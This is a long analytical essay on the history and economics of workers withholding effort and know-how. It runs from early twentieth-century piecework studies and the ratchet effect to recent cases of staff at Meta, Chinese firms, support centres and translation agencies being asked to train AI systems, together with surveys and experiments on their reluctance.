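Hoxie's *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915) gives his own conclusions, though later writers often treat it as the commission's official report. Taylor's supporters objected that many of the workplaces had never properly adopted the system. That may be true, but it doesn't help the workers in them much. *A Mental Revolution*, a collection of essays on Taylor's legacy, points out that employers who adopted time study without the rest of the system did a lot to make it unpopular with unions. Workers couldn't tell whether a manager who wanted their knowledge would also share the gains.

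### Researchers who took factory jobs

Stanley Mathewson, who ran the chamber of commerce in Springfield, Ohio, wanted to know whether workers without a union also limited their output. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) summary of his book, he took 11 jobs in two industrial centres, lived among working people and wrote down each day's events while they were fresh. Six other workers sent him similar reports, and he interviewed about 350 workers and 65 executives. He recorded 223 cases of deliberate restriction in 105 establishments.

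When workers in one department of a large tyre plant raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company immediately cut the rate. The workers then took $7 as the most the company would pay and were careful not to produce more. In another department the limit was $9 a day at 10 cents a piece, so the men built 90 pieces and stopped. Elsewhere workers hid finished pieces under their benches to hand in on a bad day. One group miscounted and reported about 5% more than it meant to, and a time-study man promptly cut the rates. Some foremen showed workers how to make time studies inaccurate.

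Other workers hid what they knew as well as how fast they could work. They discovered better ways of doing a job, used them to finish early, and then wasted time so that nobody would notice. They expected the employer to cut the rate as soon as it learned of these methods.

Mathewson also found workers who feared running out of work. This fear was strongest in construction, where the job ended once the building was finished. He wrote that "desperation is the only word" for the way many crews worked as completion approached. One manufacturer knowingly let his staff slow down when orders were scarce, and regarded the extra cost as a legitimate part of running a business with ups and downs.

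About 65% of executives said that restriction had once been a problem in their plants but that they had largely or completely ended it, usually with a new pay scheme. Yet many of Mathewson's cases came from those same plants. The executives also said they didn't cut rates, while their workers were convinced they did. A developer who asks managers whether support staff are withholding anything could easily be told, just as confidently, that they aren't.

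Mathewson's cases show that workers in many industries restricted output without a union to organise it. They can't be used to estimate how common restriction would be in a support team, because he did not try to measure its frequency and he and his helpers were looking for it. He acknowledged that people usually find what they seek, and he also knew of workers who put in long hours of unpaid overtime.

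Researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, near Chicago, watched one group much more closely. From November 1931 to May 1932, 14 men who wired and soldered telephone switching equipment worked in a separate room with an observer present. The company paid them partly according to the group's output and set a target of about 7,300 connections a day for each wireman. The men considered two complete units, or 6,000 to 6,600 connections, a fair day's work, and several stopped early when they reached that number. Their reported output varied less from day to day than the observer's counts, because they left some work unreported on good days and claimed it on bad ones. They called anyone who worked too fast a "rate buster" and might punch him on the arm.

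The researchers could see the limit, the false reports and the punches, but not the reasons for them. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson, who wrote the main account, noted that the men had little experience of rate cuts and could not clearly explain what they feared. They concluded that the limit mostly protected the group from outside interference. Critics pointed out that the company was cutting hours and laying people off in the worst of the Depression, so it was sensible to make the work last. The study ended because there was too little work to keep the room open.

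The sociologist Donald Roy spent most of a year in 1944 and 1945 operating a drill in a machine shop, and kept a diary of his output and conversations. *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (Roy, 1952) describes two kinds of loafing. On easy jobs, operators stopped at about $1.25 an hour because they expected the company to retime any job that paid more. On jobs with low piece rates, they had no hope of beating the guaranteed 85 cents an hour, so they barely tried. Working slowly also put pressure on the company to raise those rates. In both cases, the output figures misled managers about how hard the job was.

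Roy knew exactly how much effort he was holding back, which no outside observer could have measured. He knew less about the other operators, and his figures come from one shop during a wartime labour shortage. Thirty years later, the sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job in an engine plant and realised it was the one Roy had described. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he reported that operators still observed a ceiling, now 140% of the standard rate, and still saved surplus pieces for later, but that there was less conflict with managers. Burawoy thought the real puzzle was why operators worked as hard as they did, and his answer was that trying to reach the ceiling had become a game. The ceiling is well established, since two people found it independently. Burawoy's explanation is more open to dispute, because the plant's owners, market and union agreements had also changed since Roy's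 time.

The word "restriction" implies that managers are entitled to a certain amount of effort. Tom Lupton, who spent six months working in each of two British factories in 1955 and 1956, made this objection to earlier studies, according to Talking About Organizations, a podcast and website about classic management research. William Leiserson, an economist who contributed to Mathewson's book, compared workers with investors, whom nobody expects to supply capital whatever the return. The same argument applies to a support worker who doesn't share an unwritten practice. Whether that is disloyal depends partly on whether the job ever included teaching a replacement.

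### How good work raises the next target

The pattern that Taylor and Mathewson described is the ratchet effect, which develops in four steps:

1. Workers know how much they can produce, and the manager does not.
2. The manager sees what they produce and uses it to estimate what they can do.
3. The manager sets the next target, or the next price per piece, according to that estimate.
4. Workers who expect this produce less from the start, so fast workers look like slow ones.

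Suppose that the firm pays a price p for each piece, but will cut it to c for anyone who produces more than T pieces in the first period. A worker could produce y₁ pieces in the first period and y₂ in the second. Holding back to T pays if

(p − c) × y₂ > p × (y₁ − T)

The left side is what the worker would later lose from the lower price, and the right side is what they give up by stopping early now.

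In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) set up this situation with students at Texas Tech University, who stuffed real fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods. In the baseline condition, students earned 20 cents an envelope in both periods and completed an average of 34.6 in the first and 44.7 in the second. Another group learned in advance that anyone who completed more than 29 in the first period would get only 10 cents an envelope in the second. A student of average speed in this group would earn about $11.39 in total by working at full speed in both periods, or about $14.74 by stopping at 29 in the first.

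In two further conditions, the experimenters judged students in groups of seven and cut everyone's price if four or more went over 29. A student could then work at full speed and hope that the others would hold back. Some of these groups had three minutes to talk in private before they started.

| How the experimenters set the later price | Average envelopes in first period | Share completing 29 or fewer |
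|---|---|---|
| No cut | 34.6 | 24% |
| By each person's own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| By the group's output, no talking | 33.5 | 29% |
| By the group's output, after three minutes' talk | 31.7 | 53% |

When each person's output determined their own price, most people held back. When the group's output determined it and nobody could talk, restriction almost disappeared, as the free-rider argument predicts for a large team of raters. Restriction returned when people could talk, even though they worked behind screens and nobody could check who kept to an agreement. This last result is less certain than the others, because people who talk influence each other, and the difference in average output was only borderline significant when Cardella and Depew compared whole sessions.

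The experiment made the calculation easy because everybody knew the exact threshold and penalty, and there is no better or worse way to fill an envelope. The earlier studies that Cardella and Depew review had mixed results. One experiment found little sign of the ratchet effect, while another found it among Chinese factory managers who faced production targets. In a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, workers planted less during a trial period when low output could lead to a better price.

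### When workers stop hiding what they know

A firm could avoid the ratchet by promising never to cut the price but, as with a completion bonus, it gains by breaking the promise once it has what it wants. It can also get around the promise by renaming the job or bringing in new workers at a lower rate. Henry Dennison, a manufacturer who contributed to Mathewson's book, warned that even the most earnest guarantee loses all effect once workers can interpret a single case as a breach.

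In *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, Carmichael and Macleod (2000) asked when such a promise can hold. They studied new ideas as well as effort, since workers paid by the piece ought to welcome any technique that lets them produce more. Their model implies that workers in a competitive environment will inevitably restrict output and keep good ideas to themselves, but that firms sheltered from competition can use piece rates to get workers' cooperation.

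*When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman, 1995), which drew on an earlier version of their work, explains the role of competition. Suppose a firm introduces a new technique and promises to keep its piece rate fixed, so that its workers earn more. A rival can copy the technique, perhaps with the help of the firm's former employees, teach it to new workers and pay them a lower rate. The first firm then has to cut its own rate or lose business, even if its promise was sincere. Workers who understand this won't rely on the promise.

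Huberman's main case is cotton spinning in Lancashire, England, in the second half of the nineteenth century. Employers and spinners negotiated lists that fixed the rate paid for each kind of yarn and machine. The Bolton and Oldham lists determined the earnings of 75% of the county's spinners. Wages moved 5% to 10% above or below the standard as business rose and fell, but the lists stayed in place. Spinners shared in the gains from greater output, and employers held back from cutting rates. In Fall River, Massachusetts, where many early spinners came from Lancashire, rate cutting continued. Workers there moved more often between mills and occupations, and technology changed faster, so neither side had much time to build a reputation or punish a breach.

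The lists also made it harder for the industry to adopt ring spinning, a different technology, because they had grown up around one way of organising the work. An agreement that protects people who share their knowledge can slow other kinds of change.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), a laboratory study, found a substantial ratchet effect when workers and firms had no alternative to each other, but competition in the labour market nearly eliminated it. A worker who reveals a talent there can take it to another employer if the first one tries to exploit it. The result is compatible with Carmichael and Macleod's opposite conclusion about competition, because they were concerned with rivals that copy a technique and undercut the firm that shared its gains.

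A support worker who is training an AI system may not have that protection. Other companies might pay well for someone who handles hardship cases skilfully, but they will pay less if they can buy a system that does it. The worker's prospects elsewhere are then worst when the system threatens their current job.

### A machine that recorded the machinist

The closest industrial precedent for training on a worker's example is a machine tool called record-playback. Engineers at General Electric developed a version in the late 1940s. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on magnetic tape. The machine could then replay the tape to make the same part without the machinist. Kurt Vonnegut, who worked in the company's publicity department, used the idea in his novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which engineers record a lathe operator's movements and then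 no longer need him.

The tape captured only part of the machinist's tacit knowledge. If the machinist slowed down because the metal sounded wrong, the recording kept the slower movement but not the reason, and the machine slowed down at the same place on every later part. An AI system has many more examples to learn from, but if nobody recorded what the worker was responding to, it may also learn when to make an exception without learning why.

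Industry largely passed over record-playback in favour of numerical control, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with money from the US Air Force and demonstrated in 1952. Under numerical control, a programmer works out the cutting path from a drawing and puts it on tape, so no machinist has to make the part first. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers preferred numerical control partly because it gave them more control. Under record-playback, the machinist still decided how to make the part and how fast, whereas numerical control moved those decisions to an office.

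Critics of this account give technical reasons for choosing numerical control over record-playback. Numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts from mathematical descriptions, and a machinist might not be able to make a good first example by hand. A programmer could also change a design without anyone having to record it again. Noble recognised the Air Force's influence, but he thought record-playback would have suited a lot of ordinary work that didn't need such precision. The two explanations are hard to separate because a manager who wanted control could always give a technical reason, and the technical reasons were often good.

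Numerical control didn't remove the need for skill on the shop floor. Noble described operators who had to adjust speeds and correct faulty programs to get usable parts. A developer today has a similar choice between learning from workers and bypassing them, as Jiang and colleagues did at Meituan. Bypassing workers removes their power to withhold what they know, but the developer may still depend on them to notice when the system is wrong.

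### Hiding judgement instead of speed

Workers who restricted output on the shop floor relied heavily on seeing each other every day. The Hawthorne wiremen could tell who was working too fast, and the tyre builders warned newcomers. Contractors who grade AI answers from home usually can't see one another's work and may never share a project again. Newcomers have no older colleague to teach them the limit, and nobody can punish a person who ignores it. The refund team of 20 is much more like the Hawthorne wiremen, especially if its members sit together and expect to stay.

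Isolated workers can still have reasons to hold back. In Cardella and Depew's experiment, the largest effect was among people who had no contact with each other but whose own output determined their later pay. If a platform tracks each contractor's speed and pays fast ones less per task, each can decide separately to slow down. A developer who wants to benefit from free riding has to avoid using a worker's helpful corrections against that worker.

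Most of the workers in these studies were hiding how fast they could work, which a manager could in principle discover by timing the job under controlled conditions. Timing a support worker doesn't reveal the reason behind a hardship exception. Pieceworkers also lost pay when they held back, whereas support workers save time by leaving the box for reasons empty. But support workers can't hide their judgement completely while doing the job well, because each refund they grant shows something about when to make an exception.

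The workers who concealed better methods are therefore a closer match to workers correcting an AI than the ones who worked slowly. Taylor described contractors inside factories who refused to adopt improvements mid-contract because the company would cut the next price by whatever they had saved. The workers Mathewson described used their improvements but kept them secret. In a later experiment with soccer-ball makers in Pakistan, workers also discouraged a better technique. Neither Taylor nor Mathewson measured how often this happened, so their cases are better evidence of why workers conceal a method than of how many do.

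Most pieceworkers expected to keep their jobs and were protecting next year's wage. In Huberman's analysis of the Lancashire lists, employers and workers keep their promises only while they have future dealings to lose. Support workers who expect an AI system to replace them in ten months are more like Mathewson's construction crews, who slowed down as the building neared completion. A promise not to cut their pay rate would do little for them unless it came with something that lasted beyond the training, such as a job guarantee.

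## Workplaces where staff were asked to train AI

In April 2026 Meta began recording its American staff's computer use to train AI systems. *The week that Meta employees became training data*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, compared the programme with Taylor's factory studies. Meta's programme is the best documented of several recent cases in which companies asked people to teach systems that could one day do their jobs. Some of these people protested and others were glad of the money, but hardly anyone measured how their attitudes affected what the systems learned.

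### Meta's recording programme

Meta's Model Capability Initiative collected AI training data from employees' computer use. Its software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and took occasional screenshots, according to *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times on internal memos. The company's AI models struggled with ordinary computer tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu, and Meta told employees in a memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

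At this stage Meta wanted examples rather than corrections. But Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, said the longer-term aim was for AI agents to do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed them. The agents would automatically detect where a person had felt the need to step in, and do better next time. Every intervention would then serve as a correction, even if the employee didn't intend it as one.

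Platformer reports that in the same week Meta confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. The layoffs were due to start on 20 May, probably too soon for the recordings to have replaced anyone, but employees were also worried about later rounds. The Free Press Journal reports that many expected the data to train their replacements, and that one engineer called the recording "a tool of exploitation". Meta promised not to use the recordings to assess anyone's performance. That promise would help with the ratchet effect, but it doesn't address employees' fear that the finished system will replace them.

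Employees had no good way to withhold training data quietly, because they needed the dropdown menus to do their jobs and Bosworth told them they couldn't opt out on a work laptop. (Meta left its European staff out of the programme because of stricter privacy and employment laws.) So they objected openly, as the Watertown moulders had. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that on 12 May employees in at least five American offices put up flyers asking colleagues to sign a petition. More than 1,600 had signed by mid-June, and the total later passed 1,800.

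The letter they signed, *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, bases its case on privacy, consent and security. It warns that the software would inevitably collect social security numbers and health information, and objects that executives could opt out but other employees could not. It makes no argument about jobs, although some employees feared being replaced, so it probably understates the conflict of interest. Privacy complaints have legal backing, and people can sign one without admitting that they want to stay hard to replace. A developer who judged its raters' motives only from their public complaints could miss this motive.

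In early June, Meta began letting employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some of them to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). The pause was meant for sensitive tasks, such as booking a personal appointment, but employees could also have used it for any task they preferred not to teach the AI.

Meta suspended the programme on 22 June for a different reason, its failure to secure the collected data. Outlook Business reports that someone at Meta discovered on 18 June that every employee could open the data. Engineers released a fix within four hours, but it didn't work, and on 22 June an engineer warned that the databases were still exposed. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a security notice that covered 45,000 database tables, including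 private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had looked at the data improperly, while Bosworth admitted that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

Two months of protest had won employees some breaks from the recording, but the discovery of a security failure stopped it within four days. The protest may also have contributed to the shutdown, since the petition had warned of exactly this kind of disclosure and a less unpopular programme might have survived the same fault. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta still hadn't restarted the programme by mid-September, but had indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. That concession responds to the protest, since making the programme optional wouldn't fix the security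 failure.

Nobody outside Meta can tell whether its employees' hostility harmed the data. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president who oversees AI research, said the company had gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value, but Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings. Any harm was probably small for the skills Meta first wanted, because resentment barely changes how an employee uses a dropdown menu.

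A voluntary programme might have a larger problem. If Meta invited everyone to take part and the people with the most to lose declined, the company would get plenty of recordings of routine work but few of the work that only a handful of people can do. It would lack the examples it most needed, as happens when support workers withhold their most difficult hardship cases.

Meta also moved some engineers into AI teams where, by the engineers' own account, the work included labelling data. Bansal saw an internal chat in which one of them asked to swap places with a colleague who was about to be laid off. These employees were raters, since they had to judge answers rather than just use their computers. Someone who would rather lose the job than label data may label carelessly without wanting the system to fail, so a developer who found errors in their labels could easily mistake resentment for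 a deliberate attempt to make it fail.

In April, more than 600 laid-off workers from Oracle, a business software company, signed a letter asking for more severance pay and longer health coverage. They claimed that Oracle had used them to train AI systems and then fired them. The company replied that it would accept only individual letters, so they sent those too, without result. Oracle didn't answer Bansal's request for comment, and the claim rests on the workers' word. But their position matches what Gans and Landry's model predicts for workers who wait until training is finished to discuss terms.

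### Chinese workers and colleague.skill

In China, the argument has been more about written knowledge than about mouse movements. *Humans Distilled* (Zhang, 2026) describes technology companies that have begun to require staff to package their work as skill files. Qu and Han's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* cites an executive at a large software company who said that companies quietly started testing the collection of employee data in 2024, expanded it in 2025 and moved towards replacing staff on a large scale in 2026. One unnamed executive's account is weak evidence about a whole industry, but other accounts also describe the practice as routine in some workplaces.

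Xu Kejia, a Stanford student, took an internship at a Chinese technology company. According to Caixin Global's digest of its cover story on the subject, she was supposed to write animation scripts, but her real task was to teach an AI system to write with a human touch. This often took longer than writing the script herself. Only her internship was at stake, but she remarked that people who train AI might make themselves obsolete.

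Permanent staff had more at stake. Qu and Han describe an employer in Hangzhou that cut a worker's pay by 40% and later dismissed them because AI could supposedly do the job more efficiently. A court ruled this illegal.

The public argument began in late March 2026, when Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old researcher in Shanghai, released colleague.skill, the tool that turns a colleague's messages and documents into a skill file. Zhou told Qu and Han that he wanted to preserve his team's knowledge, not replace anyone, and that he was uncomfortable when people started to talk about "refining colleagues". But the project's description included a welcome to "cyber immortality", and office workers soon joked about the tool. "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared" was one popular line.

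Within a week of the project going viral, programmers had responded with tools that make a worker's documentation too general to be useful. A worker who handed in such a document would be giving degraded feedback. According to Caixin Global's digest, one of the tools got more than four million views. That figure shows how widely people shared the worry, but not how many of them handed in a vaguer document at work. The reports include no case in which an employer tested documents for this vagueness.

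Employers would have found it hard to test how much a reluctant worker had left out, because they would have needed some idea of how good the file would be if the worker had cooperated fully. Zhou and colleagues describe how the tool builds and corrects its files, but report no measurements of how well an AI system performs with one. They also warn that the project's popularity, about 18,500 bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub by late May, isn't evidence that the files improve anyone's work.

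After Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known education adviser, died in March, several developers built simulations of him from his interviews and writings. They put the resemblance at only 50% to 60%, although he had spent years explaining his judgement in public and could hardly have withheld anything from them. This rough comparison suggests that if a support worker's file turned out equally poor, the employer couldn't conclude that the worker had held back.

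Vague documentation also protects workers less than they might hope, because a company can build a skill file from existing chat messages and review comments. A support worker who writes an unhelpful guide to hardship exceptions may have already explained the same exceptions clearly to a new colleague in the team chat. To keep that knowledge from the system, the worker would have to stop helping colleagues in writing, which would make the whole team worse at its job.

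### Support workers who taught their colleagues

The support workers whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied had no such decision to make, at least at first. Their employer sold business software, and most of them worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small US businesses by chat. An AI company trained an assistant on records of the chats, including how long each one took, whether it solved the customer's problem and whether the worker was one of the employer's top performers. The assistant then suggested replies in real time, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

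The employer introduced the assistant gradually from late 2020, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't yet. The least skilled workers solved about 30% more problems an hour with the assistant. Workers with two months' experience did as well with it as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled and experienced workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

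The best workers had supplied the most valuable examples and got the least help from the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether companies should compensate people for such data. The assistant could even lower top performers' pay if they earn bonuses for outperforming their team, because those bonuses become harder to win as it brings their colleagues closer to their level. They would be worse off without losing any skill, like the workers in Cullen and colleagues' model.

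They had little chance to prevent this, because they had handled many of the chats before the assistant existed. After it arrived, they could have hidden their skill only by serving customers worse. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that once a team works through an AI assistant, withholding expertise may mean giving up the tools that make the work easier. Many support workers also have only a small stake in what a system will do in a few years, since about 60% of contact-centre workers leave their jobs every year, according to an estimate cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

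The fall in quality among the best workers is the closest any of these cases comes to a measured effect on training data. It is not evidence of sabotage, since the suggestions may have distracted people who already knew what to say, or tempted them to accept a reply slightly worse than their own. The researchers could observe how the chats went but not how well each worker could have handled them. Whatever the cause, the assistant's next round of training would draw on slightly worse examples, including some of its own suggestions that busy workers had sent on.

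The assistant used an earlier generation of AI, and a person had to send every reply. Workers who tolerated it might behave differently if they knew that their chats would train a system to answer customers directly. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a company can extract a lot of valuable know-how from work done before workers had a reason to hide what they knew.

That could be useful to the developer of the refund system. Last year's chats show workers granting hardship exceptions when there was no AI system to mislead, so they make a good comparison for this year's corrections. But they are far from a complete substitute. The workers weren't trying to teach when they approved those refunds, so the records seldom explain why one customer got an exception and another didn't. They also can't cover a policy the company introduced last month.

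### Translators who correct machine drafts

Translators were paid to correct machine translations long before chatbots existed. In this work, called post-editing, a translator fixes a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. The client or agency stores each original sentence with its corrected translation and can use these pairs to train a better translation system. Some software updates itself whenever the translator approves a sentence, so it may avoid repeating the same mistake on the next page, which helps the translator within minutes. The client may keep the improvements for years.

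In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said their income had fallen in value. People hurt by AI may have been more likely to respond, and the figures don't show that the translators' own corrections caused these losses. Refusing post-editing jobs offers translators little protection, because they can still lose clients to a system that learned from other translators' corrections.

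Post-editing usually pays less per word than translating from scratch, and this can affect the corrections even if the translator isn't trying to hold anything back. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 300 words an hour, which comes to $30. If post-editing pays 6 cents a word, they have to get through 500 words an hour to earn the same, which cuts the time for each word from 12 seconds to about seven. Stopping to improve an awkward but acceptable phrase then reduces what they earn per hour.

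Many clients want only light editing. The translation industry association TAUS published guidelines for post-editing machine translation (MT) that tell translators to "use as much of the raw MT output as possible" and to leave the style alone when the client needs only an adequate text. In that case, their corrections are incomplete by agreement. Misra and colleagues' experiments with simulated users showed how badly a system can learn from partial edits if it treats each edited text as a model answer. A client who buys light editing and then trains on the result has built that problem into the data.

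Even careful corrections carry traces of the draft. In *Post-editese* (2019), the computational linguist Antonio Toral compared machine translations that people had corrected with translations that people had written from scratch. The corrected ones used simpler and more uniform language and stayed closer to the wording of the original. A translator who starts from a machine's sentence tends to keep its structure, so a system trained on the result partly relearns its own habits. A developer who saw bland, minimal corrections from a worried translator might therefore blame the worry for something that happens anyway. Toral was not looking for conflicted translators, and his results give no sign of any.

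Translators' explanations point more to pay and working conditions than to deliberate sabotage. For *Automation Anxiety and Translators* (2020), the translation researcher Lucas Nunes Vieira examined translators' blog and forum posts. He found that much of their anxiety was about how the industry used machine translation, including the pressure on prices and speed, more than about being replaced completely. People have little reason to admit to deliberately poor work on a public forum, so the posts can't rule out strategic corrections. They do suggest that a client with disappointing data should first consider whether its rates are the cause.

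### Professionals hired by the hour

Mercor and similar firms have extended this kind of work to professions where it used to be rare. In October 2025 Bloomberg News reported that OpenAI had paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models for training its systems. The aim was to automate the spreadsheet work that banks give their junior staff. These bankers had already left those jobs, so most of the risk fell on current junior staff and students who hoped to join them.

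A banker who turned down 20 hours a week of this work would give up $3,000 a week, and the developer could hire the next applicant. The free-rider problem is worse here than in a support team, whose members can discuss it with each other.

The journalist Jack Apollo George described the same reasoning about his own work in a 2024 article for the Guardian. He was one of a group of writers, including novelists and academics, who spent several hours a week improving a chatbot's replies. George knew that he was helping an industry that might make his craft redundant, but he wrote that if journalism was going up in smoke, he might as well "get high off the fumes". The pay was better than the writers were used to, the hours were flexible and the assignments never ran out.

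He gave no hint that he taught the system badly, and he had an obvious reason to teach it well, since poor work could cost him the income. Testimony like his is limited evidence, because a rater who had deliberately slanted a scoring guide would be unlikely to tell a newspaper. But his account fits the incentives, as a contractor gains more from next week's assignment than from slightly delaying the decline of their profession.

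Near the end of a project, contractors paid by the hour may gain an incentive to make the remaining tasks last longer, as construction crews did in Mathewson's study. They can do this without teaching the AI anything false, so the developer might see higher costs before it sees worse data.

The evidence lacks a comparison of how well the same people teach AI when their own livelihood is at stake and when it isn't. A developer could, for example, ask practising tax lawyers to grade answers on tax and on another field they know equally well. If they were less careful or less accurate only on tax, that would be better evidence of a conflict of interest than interviews. A contractor's overall rating wouldn't show the difference between the two fields.

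Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued for training AI on employees rather than contractors. In a recording of a company meeting that WIRED describes, he said that AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. His argument leaves out the two groups' different stakes. Contractors agree to teach before they start and expect the work to end, whereas Meta's employees had well-paid jobs that they hoped to keep and learned about the teaching only after taking them.

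Companies can get expertise with less of a conflict of interest by hiring former practitioners, as OpenAI did with the bankers. This works best for knowledge that a whole profession shares. A former complaint handler from another company could teach the refund system tactful wording for a customer who has been in the hospital, but only the current team knows how late a hardship request can arrive and still be approved.

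## What experiments and surveys have measured

In the main experiments and surveys on workers and AI training, researchers have measured how many people fear replacement, what workers say they would hold back, how often people refuse to share material with an AI, and how people change their choices when an AI will learn from them. These studies don't show how much less accurate workers' corrections are when their jobs are threatened than when their jobs are safe, which a developer who depends on a threatened team would want to know.

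A developer can see only some of these behaviours. If five members of the refund team openly decline to let the company train on their corrections, the developer knows whose corrections are missing, but if the same five instead mark wrong refusals as better, the full team of 20 appears to be cooperating. Workers who tell a researcher that they would hold back may never do it.

### Surveys of fear and sabotage

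Many workers think AI threatens their jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that US workers on average saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. That average can hide large differences. In a team of 20, everyone might see a 20% chance, or four people might be certain they will lose their jobs while the rest see no risk. Those four would have a much stronger motive to hold back when correcting the AI than someone who saw a 20% chance.

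*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, surveyed US data workers, who train AI for a living. It found that 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's. The true shares could be lower, because unhappy workers may be more likely to answer a union's survey. Workers who expect to be replaced also don't necessarily train AI badly.

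Surveys about sabotage provide only limited evidence on whether workers deliberately give AI false corrections. In April 2026 the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence reported that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Their broad definition of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, using tools the company hadn't approved and entering company information into public chatbots. Some employees said they had deliberately produced poor work to make AI look less effective, which is the only one of these acts that resembles a false correction. Someone who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot probably does so because they like AI, not because they want it to fail. Writer also sells AI software to businesses, so it benefits if executives believe their current AI strategy is in trouble.

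In June 2026, Software Finder, a site that helps businesses choose software, asked 1,005 US workers about resistance to AI rather than sabotage. According to Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% said they held back because they feared becoming replaceable. But only 16% believed their company was adopting AI because it was useful, rather than because of hype or pressure from competitors. Some resistance may therefore reflect an honest opinion that the tools aren't much good. A support worker with that opinion might mark the AI's drafts harshly without trying to protect their job.

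People who resisted AI earned $65,645 a year on average, compared with $81,526 for those who embraced it. Fortune suggests that managers and other well-paid people with secure jobs are more likely to adopt AI. If so, developers who see enthusiasm among managers may still know little about the people who will make the corrections.

Psychologists use the term knowledge hiding for deliberately concealing something that a colleague has asked for. Catherine Connelly and colleagues described three forms of it in *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (2012). People may pretend not to know, explain that they aren't allowed to tell, or give an incomplete or misleading answer. A support worker could do any of these when the system prompts them for the reason behind a hardship exception. Pretending not to know and refusing to tell would both be withheld feedback, while a misleading answer could be degraded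 or strategic feedback.

Researchers have recently begun to study whether AI at work makes employees hide more of what they know. They mostly use questionnaires in which people rate both their worries about AI and how much they hide from colleagues. Someone who distrusts their employer may score high on both, even if neither causes the other. The questionnaires also measure hiding knowledge from a person rather than from an AI. Someone might refuse to train an AI but gladly help a colleague, or the reverse.

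### What workers said they would hold back

An experiment can separate the effect of AI training from a general distrust of employers. Cullen and colleagues ran one alongside their model of wages after training. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each to watch one of two short animated videos. Both videos showed AI handling customer-service conversations, filing expense reports and making slides. One also explained that AI systems can learn these skills from recordings of people at work, for example by studying how the best support workers deal with difficult customers.

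The other video did not mention that work records can train AI, but it did warn viewers that AI might be able to replicate some of their tasks. The experiment therefore measured the effect of learning about this training, not of fearing replacement in general. The table shows how the workers who learned about the training differed from the others.

| What Cullen and colleagues asked about | Difference among workers who learned about the training |
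|---|---|
| Unwillingness to share knowledge, averaged over up to five questions | 35% higher |
| Willingness to share work information held in personal messages or AI chats | 6.38% lower |
| Working more slowly, less well or more secretively if monitored | 19% higher, not statistically significant |
| Accepting a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individual work | 10% more likely |
| Accepting a pay cut in return for a ban on AI that automates core tasks | 3% more likely |
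| Letting researchers train AI on today's survey answers | 3% lower, borderline significant |
| Price for a 100-minute survey to train AI | $13 (25%) higher, not statistically significant |
| The same price after a warning that others could do the survey instead | $4 (10%) higher |

The 35% figure is a relative change, so it could describe a rise from 10% to 13.5% of workers or from 40% to 54%. The measure behind it combines questions about recording a demonstration of one's skills, writing detailed documentation, accepting more monitoring, and handing over personal messages and AI chats. Some of these are unpleasant for reasons unrelated to AI, but that was equally true for both groups.

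The first five rows cover what people said they would do. Only the third row covers degraded work, and that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Workers who learned about the training were clearly less keen to volunteer what they knew, but there is only weak evidence that they would do their ordinary work worse. Cullen and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone would give the AI a wrong example.

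These answers could understate how a real team would react. Cullen and colleagues tested everyone on which data matter most for building AI, and workers who had seen the video about training still averaged only 1.5 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.0 for the others. A support worker who has watched the system pick up their own phrases would probably understand better which data matter. The answers could also overstate the reaction, because telling a researcher that you would refuse has no consequences, and some people may have guessed which answer the video was meant to encourage.

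The participants were also unlike a typical support team. Those on a salary earned about $86,500 on average, and 72% of all participants managed someone. But most did have information they could withhold. More than 80% believed they knew things about dealing with clients that their employer hadn't written down, and about 60% had useful work information in personal messages or their own AI chats.

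The video also changed some people's views about who owns their work records. About 11% of those who learned about the training strongly disagreed that an employer should own recordings and other by-products of the job, compared with 5.8% of those who didn't.

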